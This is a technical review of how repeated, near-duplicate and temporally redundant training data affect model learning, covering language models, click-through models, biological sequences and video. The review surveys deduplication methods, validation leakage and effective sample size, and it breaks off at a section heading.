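A rough estimate of the storage needed makes the conjecture look doubtful. At the worst repeat count for Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model, the repeated subset held about 4.7 million tokens. Memorizing them perfectly removes a loss of about 2.9 nats, or 4.2 bits, per token, which requires storing about 20 million bits. *Requential Coding* (2026), which measures how much a model has learned by compressing it, cites about 4 bits per parameter as an empirical limit on what language models can hold. Chudnovsky and colleagues' model has 169 million parameters outside its embeddings, so the repeated text would fill about 3% of that capacity. For Hernandez and colleagues' model, with 100 million repeated tokens, the figure is about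 9%. Models may store text far less efficiently in the middle of training, so this estimate doesn't rule out the conjecture.

In Chudnovsky and colleagues' runs, the worst repeat count hardly depended on training length. Repeated data always made up 10% of training, so the worst subset for a given model must have grown in proportion to the length of the run. This is also hard to explain if the peak came when the subset reached the amount of text a model could hold, because the worst subset would then be the same size however long the run. The number of times a model sees a document therefore seems to matter more than the total amount it has to store.

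The second descent doesn't always happen either. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a model for 100 epochs on a dataset about forty times too small for it by the Chinchilla rule. Held-out loss was lowest at epoch 16, at 4.015, then rose for the rest of the run and ended well above its level after the first epoch. A longer run might have recovered. But this run repeated its entire dataset, while Hernandez and colleagues' runs always included some fresh text, which may be what helps a model recover after it has memorized the rest.

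*Requential Coding* provides some evidence that memorized information builds up with each pass. It computes an upper bound on held-out loss by adding a penalty for the information stored in the model to the training loss. When the researchers trained a model for several epochs on 100 million tokens, the penalty rose faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was lowest at around one epoch. The bound is too pessimistic as a forecast of held-out loss, since language models usually keep improving for at least a few epochs. But the penalty rose gradually, which fits memorization that accumulates over the whole run better than a sudden switch to memorizing.

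### Copying suffers more than overall loss

Hernandez and colleagues also looked for damage to particular skills, including copying from earlier in the text, which works the same way whatever the text is about. Language models copy partly with induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads let a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each token.

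The copying test measured the models' loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated eleven times. With 3% repeated data in training, at the most damaging repeat count, models copied as badly as models three times smaller trained without repeated data, while their held-out loss was no worse than that of such a model 1.15 times smaller. Normally, a model predicts each further copy of the paragraph better than the last. In two-layer models trained on 50% repeated data, loss at the most damaging repeat count was much higher and did not fall from one copy to the next.

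In a second test, the researchers gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly the heads attended to the token that followed an earlier match, which they call prefix matching. With 3% repeated data, the prefix matching score fell as much as it would if the models were 32% smaller on average.

The effect shows up in individual words. In the same paragraph, the name "Potters" splits into the tokens "Pot" and "ters". A one-layer model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot" in the name's last three appearances, while a model trained with 10% repeats gave it less than 4%. In the invented word "unDursleyish", a two-layer model trained on unique text gave "ley" a probability of 68%, and the one trained with repeats gave it 0.4%. The two-layer model trained with repeats did slightly better on some other names.

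Damaged induction heads are unlikely to be the root cause, however. Induction heads need two layers, yet one-layer models also showed double descent and copied worse. When repeated data made up a larger share of training, copying still suffered more than overall loss, but prefix matching did not always do so. Hernandez and colleagues investigated whether the induction heads in a two-layer model had weakened or other heads were interfering, but found no clear evidence for either. The damage to copying is well supported, but it is still unclear whether it causes the rise in held-out loss or results from it.

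Repetition can also help circuits of this kind form. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) trained small transformers on an associative recall task, in which the model has to find a value that appeared earlier next to a given key. Attention heads learned to focus on the few relevant tokens, and they learned this sooner when the training data contained repetition. The speed-up was clearest on the training data, where overfitting can't be detected. A circuit may therefore form faster with repeats and still get worse later, once memorizing individual documents lowers the loss more than copying does.

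Hernandez and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment shows that some of the damage outlasts the memorized text. They pre-trained models on text that was 90% repeats, using the most harmful repeat count, and then fine-tuned them on Python code. Before fine-tuning, the largest model performed only as well as a clean model 73 times smaller. After fine-tuning, its loss on Python was still as high as that of a model 1.6 times smaller trained on Python from scratch, and it also did worse than a model pre-trained on unique text. The fine-tuned model quickly forgot the repeated text, which should have removed the whole handicap if memorized text had only been taking up space. Most of the handicap did disappear, so the two explanations may each account for part of it. The repetition was extreme, though, and the experiment measured loss on code rather than success at coding tasks.

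### Where the memorizing happens

It is easier to see which parameters memorize in models that predict whether a person will click on an advertisement or product. These models are supervised and trained on records of past clicks, not pre-trained like language models. They consist of an embedding table, which holds a short list of learned numbers for each ID, such as a user, product or product category, and a few ordinary network layers that combine these numbers into a prediction.

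Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, studied click-through rate models using data from Alibaba's advertising system. Accuracy on the next day's clicks rose throughout the first epoch and dropped sharply at the start of the second. The same thing happened on two public datasets. The Alibaba training set had about 10 million examples and 22 million IDs, and the rarer half of the IDs made up only 2.5% of all appearances.

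Weight decay, dropout and a smaller network all failed to prevent the collapse, which occurred even when the table held a single number per ID. A much lower learning rate reduced it, as did removing or merging rare IDs, but these changes made the model worse overall. Removing product IDs and browsing histories eliminated the collapse but also made the model less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the timing to what the embedding tables contain. During the first epoch, the upper layers work with embeddings that haven't been trained on the current example. From the second epoch on, the embeddings of rare IDs already reflect whether that example ended in a click. To check this, the researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could separate clicked from unclicked examples using only the embeddings. Separation jumped on the training data at the start of the second epoch but stayed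 flat on the test data. The upper layers quickly learn to rely on this click information, which the embeddings don't contain for new examples.

In another experiment, only part of the model was trained after the first epoch. Accuracy collapsed when the embeddings were frozen and only the upper layers were trained, but fell much less when the upper layers were frozen and only the embeddings were trained. Answers stored in the embedding table are therefore not enough to cause the full collapse; the rest of the network also has to learn to use them.

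Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) based a remedy on this in *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*. They reset the embedding table to random values at the start of each epoch but kept the upper layers, which removed the collapse for five types of model on two public datasets. After two epochs, AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random clicked example above a random unclicked one) was 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points higher than after one ordinary epoch. The simplest model, trained for eight epochs on one of the datasets, behaved at the start of each epoch almost as if the data were new. They also tried other variants, including freezing the embeddings from the second epoch onwards, but these either overfitted or failed to learn properly.

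Something similar happens in language models that have a lookup table. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied n-gram memory, a table that stores a learned vector for each short sequence of tokens. The model looks up the last two or three tokens and adds their vector to its own representation of the text. The researchers trained a small transformer with and without such tables on about 50 million tokens, replayed in the same order. With tables, training and held-out loss fell together during the first epoch, then moved apart in steps, and most of each step came just after a new epoch began. Without tables, the gap stayed comparatively small. In the model where the researchers first noticed the effect, held-out loss after nearly three epochs was 1.68 bits per byte with tables and 1.08 without them.

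The loss gap was largest for rare sequences. Yu and colleagues trace this to continuations missing from the training text. Suppose a three-token sequence appears once in the training data, followed by the word C. Each time the model sees it again, training raises the score of C and lowers the scores of all other words. This can continue until C has a probability of 1, so the model gives less and less probability to the other words that follow the sequence in new text. Repeating the data doesn't add any of the missing continuations. As two-token sequences became more frequent, the share followed by a word unseen in training fell at almost the same rate as the loss gap, with exponents of 0.23 and 0.25.

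An ordinary transformer partly corrects for this because different sequences share the same parameters, so what the model learns about one phrase also supports plausible continuations of similar phrases. The table removes much of this sharing. To test that, Yu and colleagues excluded a random 2% of three-token sequences from the loss from the second epoch onwards. The gap for those sequences grew by 0.007 nats during that epoch, compared with 1.018 without the exclusion. For a comparable 2% that stayed in training, it grew by about 1.0 in both cases. Memorizing one sequence therefore did almost nothing to the gap on another. In this model, the harm is limited to each rare sequence, so the result doesn't explain how repeating 10% of the text can damage what a model learns from the other 90%.

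As in the click models, freezing the tables after the first epoch did not prevent the gap, because the rest of the network could still learn to use the values stored in them. Ignoring the table for rare sequences reduced the gap, as did a larger corpus. With about 1 billion tokens per epoch, twenty times as many as in the main experiments, the gap after three epochs was only 0.22 nats. The researchers chose settings that made the gap large, including a learning rate for the tables 128 times that of the rest of the model, so a tuned model might show a smaller gap. They measured only loss and left any harm to downstream tasks for future work.

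These cases may all involve sparse use of parameters. Few examples update the vector for a product ID or a rare phrase, so repeated training can fit the vector to those examples without opposing updates from others. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse to a lesser degree, because they send each token through only some of their parameters. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jha and colleagues, which found that such models overfit repeated data more than ordinary models and start to degrade after fewer repeats. In Xue and colleagues' T5 experiments, a similar design also made repetition more harmful.

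## When do two different documents act as the same sample?

The experiments so far repeated exact copies. Real datasets also contain documents that differ by a few words, or that make the same point in different words or another language. Two documents act as the same sample when the second pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as the first instead of teaching it something new. Developers have removed near-copies for years, and models trained without them usually do as well or better. Documents that share only their meaning are harder to judge. Stronger models treat them as more alike, but no experiment has measured how much harm they do.

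### How to find near-copies

The standard reference on near-copies, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), searched four English datasets for them: C4, Wikipedia, RealNews (a news collection) and LM1B (a set of single news sentences). The creators of C4 and RealNews had already removed some copies with simpler methods.

One of their two searches looks for any passage of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. It joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts every position by the text that follows it. Identical passages then end up next to each other, so a single scan finds them. The method deletes the passage from one document and keeps the rest of that document.

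The other search finds whole documents that are nearly the same. It splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences and calculates the Jaccard index, the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. A page of 104 words has 100 such sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. If two pages of this length differ only in two widely spaced words, they share 90 of 110 sequences, so their index is 0.82.

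C4 has 360 million documents, or about 65 million billion pairs, far too many to compare directly. Lee and colleagues used MinHash, a method that stores a short numerical signature for each document and compares only pairs whose signatures partly match. With their settings, the chance that a pair with Jaccard index *s* is compared at all is

1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The chance that two documents are compared is 99.5% if their Jaccard index is 0.8, 30% if it is 0.7 and 1.6% if it is 0.6. A compared pair must then pass a stricter check, based on how many edits would turn one text into the other, to count as duplicates. Pages that share a template but differ in many of their words mostly remain as separate documents.

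The table gives the share of each dataset that the searches flagged.

| Dataset | Training examples with a near-copy in the training set | Training tokens inside an exact 50-token repeat | Validation examples with a near-copy in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

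The low figure for exact repeats in LM1B is misleading because 90% of its examples are shorter than 50 tokens, too short to count as a match. Much of the copied text in C4 came from computer-generated pages, such as flight adverts that differed only in the cities and dates. In RealNews and LM1B, the usual cause of repeats was several news sites running the same article.

Repeat counts in C4 were much less uniform than in the controlled experiments. Most groups of near-copies were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had 250,933. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

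### Why held-out loss can look too good

The last column of the table matters for held-out losses because researchers usually make a validation set by setting aside a random part of a dataset. If the dataset contains near-copies, some end up in both the training and validation sets, and the model can then predict part of the validation text from memory.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect on models that other teams had already released. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 21.77 on the official validation set. Its perplexity was 10.11 on the examples with a near-copy in the training data and 23.58 on the rest, so the official figure was about 8% too low. The difference in loss is 0.08 nats, or 2.5%. The typical rise in loss at the worst repeat count in Chudnovsky and colleagues' runs was not much larger, so an overlap of 5% could hide most of such a rise.

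Text that sites copy may also be easier to predict in the first place, which would explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence because they changed the training data and kept the validation text the same. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters for about two epochs on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. They also trained three models with 110 million parameters on each version. All the models did about equally well on validation text without copies in C4, but the models trained on the original dataset did much better on validation text with copies there.

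Muennighoff and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models with 146 million parameters on 100 million tokens from either C4 or a more heavily deduplicated version. The models trained on deduplicated text had higher loss on validation text from ordinary C4. Overlap between C4's training and validation text could explain this, but deduplicated text is also a slightly different mixture from ordinary web text, which puts those models at a disadvantage on that test. The best number of epochs was 59 for both versions, so leftover copies in C4 don't seem to have distorted their results on how long to train.

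*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* describes a cleaned version of a standard dataset for training models to predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. This is supervised training on measured examples, not pre-training. The researchers removed 1,451 redundant training examples. Scores on data held out from the training set fell, while scores on a separate test set rose, so choosing between the two datasets by held-out score would have meant keeping the redundant examples.

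### What removing near-copies changes

Deduplication slightly lowered perplexity on other datasets. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without exact repeats had a perplexity almost 3 points lower on Wikipedia than the model trained on the original C4. Perplexity varied by about 1 point between smaller models trained in the same way. Deduplication reduced copying from the training data much more. When Lee and colleagues had the models generate text without a prompt after one epoch of training, 1.9% of the original model's tokens were in copied passages of at least 50 tokens, compared with less than 0.2% for both deduplicated models.

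Lee and colleagues did not test downstream tasks, but *FineWeb2 (2025)*, which describes a multilingual web dataset, did so for several languages. Its developers trained models on 350 billion tokens per language, using the data before and after removing near-copies. Removing them generally improved downstream scores, but the gain varied widely between languages, with no clear link to how much text a language had.

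The FineWeb2 developers also repeated some of the documents left after deduplication, based on how many copies each had originally had. This helped even in languages where deduplication had done little, so the number of copies seems to give some indication of how useful a document is. Lee and colleagues had raised a related concern that some tasks, such as answering factual questions from memory, need the model to memorize text.

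Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, compared a redundant dataset with its deduplicated version at an equal token budget. A language model had read 167,034 patient histories and produced 2.51 billion tokens of training items, such as questions with answers. Software attached text from the patient's history to each item, so different items consisted mostly of the same text. In one typical item, two copies of the history made up 72% of the text and the new fact made up 0.3%. Overall, 79% of the tokens were redundant.

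Lazem and Teahan continued pre-training an existing model for clinical text on 174 million words from either version. They then froze the model and trained a linear probe to find disease names in human-labelled text. The scores are F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of guesses that were right, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
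| Original | 0.672 | 0.603 |
| Without the attached histories | 0.688 | 0.616 |
| Fully deduplicated | 0.701 | 0.617 |

Deduplication also helped at two shorter training lengths on both test sets. The size of the gain on the first test set is uncertain because scores varied by about 0.02 between runs. With a fixed budget, the original version also contains much less distinct text, so the gain from deduplication reflects both the text that the copies displaced and any harm they did. A gain of one to three points is modest for a dataset that was four-fifths redundant. The model had already learned from other clinical text before this stage, which may have limited the damage.

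### Near-copies at the scale of trillions of tokens

Developers now combine many public datasets, which creates duplicates that don't exist within any single dataset. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, prepared data for a recent large run. The team collected 152 datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Many of them draw on the same sources, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

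Marin searched for copies across the whole collection instead of within each dataset. It removed 12% of documents (2.33 billion) but only 8% of tokens (2.13 trillion), because the removed documents were shorter than average. A separate step removed 13.66 billion tokens from documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark's test answers. That is less than 0.1% of the data, but leaked answers directly inflate the downstream scores that developers use to judge a model.

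Deduplication at this scale still leaves copies behind. Chudnovsky and colleagues list near-copies, reworded templates and web pages with redundant content among those that remain. Pages with redundant content may share no long run of words, so a search based on wording can miss them.

### When a translation acts like a copy

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that whether two documents are duplicates depends on the model as well as the text. A weak model processes an English page and its German translation as unrelated strings of tokens, but a stronger model represents the meaning they share, so training on the second page may largely repeat what it learned from the first.

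Kazdan and colleagues compared documents' gradients to test whether different documents act as the same sample. A document's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the direction in which training on that document would change the model. If two documents' gradients point the same way, training on either one changes the model in much the same way. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

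They took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered versions of each. Some versions had 5% of their characters swapped, 5% of their words deleted or every other letter capitalized. Others were translations into Chinese, French or German. For each model, they compared each original page's gradient with the gradients of its altered versions and of unrelated English pages.

In smaller and weaker models, several kinds of altered page had gradients no more similar to the original's than an unrelated English page did, and some were less similar. The gradients mostly reflected surface features such as the language or the capital letters. In stronger models, the altered versions were consistently closer to the original than unrelated pages were. Early in training, gradient similarity was no better than chance at distinguishing an altered version from an unrelated page. It became more reliable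 as training went on, and this took fewer steps in larger models.

This is good evidence that stronger models treat documents with the same meaning as more alike. But a German translation still teaches the model German words and grammar, which the English original can't do. Even when the similarity is fairly high, part of each update is different.

### Do larger datasets contain more documents that say the same thing?

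Kazdan and colleagues also looked at how crowded a dataset becomes as it grows. They used a separate model to turn about 190 million deduplicated web pages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and found each page's nearest neighbour in the sample.

A page's nearest neighbour is naturally closer in a larger sample. If the embeddings were spread evenly in *d* dimensions, the gap between a page and its nearest neighbour (1 minus their cosine similarity) would shrink in proportion to *N*^(−2/*d*), where *N* is the number of pages in the sample. With 128 dimensions, the smallest size they used, ten times as many pages would narrow the gap by only about 3.5%.

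The measured gap followed a power law of this kind up to about a million pages. Beyond ten million it shrank much faster, so pages with very similar content were more common than one would expect from the smaller samples. Kazdan and colleagues repeated the test on 44 million pages written by a language model. This time the gap departed from the power law at a sample size about ten times smaller, which they take as a sign that synthetic text is less diverse.

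Sampling itself could explain part of both results. Suppose a page has one twin among the 190 million, either a near-copy that deduplication missed or a different page with the same meaning. A random sample of a million pages would include that twin only 0.5% of the time, but a sample of 100 million would include it 53% of the time. Such pairs would therefore be hard to detect in small samples and common in large ones. The synthetic dataset was also about four times smaller, so a sample of a given size was about four times as likely to include a page's twin. That could account for a good part of the tenfold difference even if both datasets had the same share of twins.

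### How many independent samples is a redundant dataset worth?

Kazdan and colleagues combine these two findings in a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent documents that would carry as much information as a redundant set:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*)

Here *n* is the number of documents in training, *K* is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. If ρ is 0, documents with the same meaning count as much as unrelated ones, and the effective size is *n*.

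The formula follows the same reasoning as the example of averaging 100 measurements, where copies got too much weight. Each document's gradient is partly random, and averaging *n* independent gradients divides the variance of that random part by *n*. If each document's meaning is drawn at random from *K* equally common ones, a document shares its meaning with (*n* − 1)/*K* others on average. Each one raises the variance by ρ times its value for independent documents, so the total is 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K* times that value.

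In a dataset of 10 million documents with 5 million distinct meanings, each document has about two partners. If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, and the dataset is equivalent to 8.3 million independent documents. The table includes other values of ρ and a dataset ten times larger with the same number of meanings.

| Similarity ρ | Effective size of 10 million documents | Effective size of 100 million documents | Upper limit (*K*/ρ) |
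|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 million | 33 million | 50 million |
| 0.5 | 5.0 million | 9.1 million | 10 million |
| 1 | 3.3 million | 4.8 million | 5 million |

Ten times as much text would quadruple the dataset's effective size for a weak model with a ρ of 0.1, but would less than double it for a strong model with a ρ of 0.5. If ρ rises with model size, as the gradient measurements suggest, the same dataset has a smaller effective size for a larger model.

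In real data, some meanings are more common than others, so Kazdan and colleagues define *K* as 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each meaning's share of the dataset. Common meanings dominate this sum. If a single template filled 1% of a dataset, *K* could not exceed 10,000, however varied the other 99% was. The formula would then give a very low limit for a dataset that still contained plenty to learn from.

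Exact repeats show why the effective size isn't a literal count of useful documents. Exact copies have a ρ of 1, so if every document appears twice, the effective size is the same as after one pass, and the second pass should add nothing. In practice, a second epoch helps almost as much as fresh text. Under the formula, extra documents also always add a little or nothing, but models trained for many epochs on a small dataset can get worse. The formula describes the noise in an average of gradients at one moment, and leaves out both the gains from taking more small steps and the harm from memorizing.

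### Exact copies as a stand-in for shared meaning

To measure the effect on training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. They drew documents at random, so small pools produced many repeats, and compared each run with one on text with almost no repeats. They measured only training and held-out loss, not performance on downstream tasks.

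With a small pool, held-out loss for the smaller models followed the usual scaling trend. For larger models it was above the trend, and the gap grew with model size. A developer who tested a dataset on small models could therefore overestimate how well a large model trained on it would perform.

This pattern can be explained without any change in how models represent meaning. The larger models trained on more tokens, so they went through the same pool more often. If a document has about 1,000 tokens, a pool of 100,000 documents holds 100 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model would go through it about 7 times and the largest about 69 times. The largest model also has ten times as many parameters to memorize with. Chai and Xiong's measure of repetition, *z*, is about 2 for the smallest model and more than 200 for the largest. Based on the experiments with exact repeats,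 we would expect a much larger penalty for the largest model.

Kazdan and colleagues fitted the rise in loss with

relative increase in loss = *a* × *C*^β × *K*^−γ,

where *C* is compute and *a*, β and γ are fitted constants. Predictions from this formula were off by 0.77% on average. They also estimated *K* without knowing the pool size, from the average similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,001 documents have an average similarity of 0.73 to their nearest neighbours, that it would be 0.70 without repeats, and that an exact copy has a similarity of 1. The share of documents with a copy in the sample is then 0.03/0.30, or 10%, and

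*K* = 100,000/(−ln 0.9) ≈ 950,000.

The average error with estimated pool sizes was 0.90%, almost as low. But when documents share only their meaning, the similarity of a match is below 1 and has to be calibrated. If the similarity were 0.9 in the same example, the estimate would fall to about 620,000.

The argument has a gap because every repeat in these runs was an exact copy. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize documents with the same meaning, so they used exact copies as a worst case. Exact copies have a similarity of 1 for every model, however weak, so we can't tell from these runs whether a rising ρ makes repetition more harmful. A simpler formula that depended only on √*C*/*K* underestimated the loss of the largest run on the smallest pool, and Kazdan and colleagues read this as support for a rising ρ. But ρ can't rise when the copies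 are exact, so the extra harm must have another cause. The most obvious candidate is the larger models' greater ability to memorize.

A direct test would be to train three large models on the same documents, adding exact copies for the first, translations or paraphrases for the second, and fresh text for the third, all of equal length. If the second model performed about the same as the first, repeating meaning would be as harmful as repeating exact text. Many developers expect paraphrases to be less harmful, since they add them to their data as a remedy for repetition.

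### Related sequences in proteins and DNA

Biological sequences provide some evidence of how near-copies that share few exact passages affect downstream performance. Related organisms carry similar versions of the same gene, so a large collection contains many versions of each gene. *The OMG dataset* describes a collection of genetic sequences for training a model on both DNA and proteins. It reports that the model did better on downstream tasks after near-copies were removed, which were found by comparing embeddings, much as Kazdan and colleagues did for web pages.

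Two other experiments are consistent with these collections being redundant, although neither specifically removed copies. In *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) scored RNA and protein sequences by their estimated influence on the model and kept only 200,000. Models pre-trained on these sequences did better on downstream tasks than models pre-trained on random selections ten times larger. Wu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, but the scoring may also have selected better sequences.

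Satter, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Pruning DNA Sequence*, dropped each DNA sequence from training once the model predicted it well. Ordinary training on these datasets lasts dozens of epochs, so this mainly removes repeat passes over sequences the model has already learned. The remaining sequences never appeared more often than they would have in the full run. Depending on the threshold, the method saved 3% to 96% of the data processing. Moderate savings improved downstream scores by up to 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the largest savings lowered them only slightly. Removing sequences at random gave lower scores for the same savings, so the gain came from which sequences were dropped.

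Removing related sequences can also go too far. *recAMPLIFY (2026)*, which describes a protein model, defends training on less heavily deduplicated data. A common alternative groups proteins that match in at least half of their positions and keeps one from each group. Large groups often form because many organisms have kept versions of the same protein, and the variation among them is evidence about which changes the protein can tolerate. Keeping one protein per group discards that evidence and gives more weight to isolated sequences, which are more likely to be sequencing errors. The paper cites an earlier model with 350 million parameters that matched or beat one with 15 billion on a validation set. However, the two models differed in more than their data, and validation results are weak evidence for downstream performance.

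## Does redundancy across time or inside one input have the same effect?

Redundancy across time or inside one input can also lower downstream performance, but mostly for different reasons than repeated documents do. Neighbouring frames of a video look almost alike, so a model that trains on them in order sees near-duplicates one after another. Shuffling the same data largely removes the harm. When the part of an input that a model has to fill in is visible elsewhere in the same input, the training task becomes too easy, even if the model sees every input only once.

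### Repeating text in blocks

Chai and Xiong tested the effect of order while keeping the amount of repetition fixed. They trained models with 59 million to 511 million parameters on the same 1 billion unique tokens of web text, split into shards. Some models trained on the whole dataset in every epoch, with the shards either in the same order each time or reshuffled. Others trained on each shard several times in a row and then never again.

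Reshuffling the shards changed held-out loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte, but repeating each shard in a row raised it by up to 0.46. For models of this size on this dataset, ordinary repetition for up to 32 epochs lowered the loss by at most about 0.10 compared with a single epoch. The worst run must therefore have ended with a loss at least 0.35 bits per byte higher than that of a model trained for one epoch.

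Repeating shards in a row also nearly closed the gap between the loss on new text and on text the model had trained on. In the largest model, with eight repeats, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte. A small gap usually suggests little memorization, but it was not an improvement here because held-out loss rose as the gap shrank. Loss on the training text must therefore have risen even more, so the model probably retained little from earlier shards.

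This differs from ordinary over-repetition, where the model fits its training data better and new text worse. A developer could still miss the problem, because after the first pass over a shard the model is training on text it has just seen, so the logged training loss would probably look low. Chai and Xiong ran each setting once and measured only loss, so the effect on downstream tasks is unknown.

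### Training on video in the order it was filmed

Developers normally shuffle video frames or clips so that each batch (the group of samples used for one update) mixes many scenes. A robot or camera that learns while it records can't do this. In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) measured what a model loses without shuffling. They trained image models from scratch on a 12-hour video of a walk through London, keeping 3.75 frames per second, or about 162,000 frames. The models were masked autoencoders (MAEs), which hide 75% of the patches in an image and learn to reconstruct the missing pixels.

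The training procedure moved a window of 2,048 frames, about nine minutes of footage, along the video one frame at a time. At each position, the model trained on a random quarter of the frames in the window. Each frame was therefore used about 512 times within a short part of the run and never again. The comparison run trained for the same number of steps on batches drawn at random from the whole video, so it also used each frame about 512 times, but spread over the whole run. As in the text experiment, both runs used the same data with the same amount of repetition.

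When a model trains on a video in order, consecutive batches share almost all their frames, and the frames within each batch resemble each other. To separate these effects, the researchers shuffled the frames once and then moved the same window along the shuffled sequence. Consecutive batches still overlapped almost completely, but each batch now contained frames from all over London.

The similarity scores come from DINOv2, an existing image model that turns each frame into a list of features. Similarity within a batch is the average cosine similarity between pairs of frames. Similarity to the next batch is based on each frame's closest match in that batch, so it is higher than within-batch similarity even for random batches.

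The downstream tests were Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and ADE20K, which covers many kinds of scene. Both require the fine-tuned model to label every pixel. The score is mean intersection over union, a 0 to 100 measure of how well the predicted areas overlap with the true ones. The table gives results for a small model (ViT-S, about 22 million parameters) and a larger one (ViT-B, about 86 million).

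| Order of the London frames | Similarity within a batch | Similarity to the next batch | Cityscapes, small / larger | ADE20K, small / larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 0.171 | 0.738 | 63.5 / 67.8 | 25.9 / 32.9 |
| Shuffled once, then moving window | 0.171 | 0.999 | 63.9 / 68.8 | 26.0 / 32.3 |
| Original order, moving window | 0.665 | 1.000 | 61.3 / 58.2 | 23.9 / 26.2 |

Overlap between batches did no visible harm, because the first two rows have nearly the same scores. Scores dropped only when the frames within a batch were similar. Overlap between batches also did no visible harm on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. The small model classified 77.4% of test images correctly whether it was pre-trained on random batches or on a moving window over the shuffled images. The larger model got 81.5% with random batches and 81.6% with the moving window.

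Similarity within a batch was 0.665 for the London video in its original order, 0.171 for the same frames shuffled, and 0.004 for ImageNet. The fairer comparison is between the two London orderings, because ImageNet differs from the video in much more than redundancy.

### How large the drop is

Near-duplicate batches hurt the larger model more. On Cityscapes, it lost 9.6 points compared with random batches and scored below the small model, which lost 2.2. A larger model of the same design scored 51.0 without pre-training, so training on the video in order gave the larger model less than half the benefit of training on random batches.

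The drop also depends on the test. After fine-tuning to classify ImageNet photographs, the small model scored 77.1% if it had first trained on the video in order and 77.0% if it had trained on random batches. Fine-tuning on so many labelled photographs apparently made up for whatever the in-order training lacked. When the researchers froze the network and trained only a small classifier on its features, the small model scored 33.4% after in-order training and 40.0% after random batches, and the larger model scored 37.3% and 46.4%.

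Martinović and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning several times, and the standard deviations on the two pixel-labelling tasks were at most 0.7 points. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained networks each time, so these figures leave out the variation between pre-training runs. But performance also dropped after pre-training on kitchen videos, dashcam videos and a long recording of one person's daily life, with the larger model losing 2.0, 2.4 and 3.8 points respectively on Cityscapes.

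Other training methods did worse on the London video in its original order. After pre-training with MoCo v3, the small model scored 68.7% on ImageNet, below the 71.9% of a network with no pre-training. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, which trains a model to give different images different features. If a batch contains many views of the same street, the method pushes apart images that should have similar features. An MAE reconstructs each image separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

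### How many independent frames are in a batch?

The formula for effective sample size gives a rough idea of how redundant such a batch is. If all *n* frames show the same scene, it becomes

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)),

where ρ is the similarity between any two frames. With 512 frames and a ρ of 0.665, the result is 512/340.8, or about 1.5 independent frames. For the shuffled London frames, with a ρ of 0.171, it is about 5.8, and for ImageNet, with a ρ of 0.004, it is about 168.

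These numbers rank the three cases correctly, but their sizes shouldn't be taken literally. The small model scored almost as well after training on random batches of London frames as after training on ImageNet (63.5 against 64.0 on Cityscapes, and 25.9 against 26.9 on ADE20K). A thirtyfold difference in useful data per batch should have produced a much larger gap in scores.

The likely reason is that ρ in the formula should be the similarity between the random parts of two samples' gradients, but the measured 0.665 is the similarity between features from another model. Two frames of the same street can have similar features and still train an MAE differently, because the method takes random crops of each frame and hides random patches.

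Martinović and colleagues also measured gradients in part of the network's last block. Consecutive batches from the ordered video shared almost all their frames, yet their gradients had a slightly negative cosine similarity on average, compared with close to zero for random batches. Batches with nearly identical features can therefore produce dissimilar updates. These measurements compare whole batches, but the formula requires the similarity between individual frames within a batch, which the researchers did not report.

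### More frames, more passes or more footage

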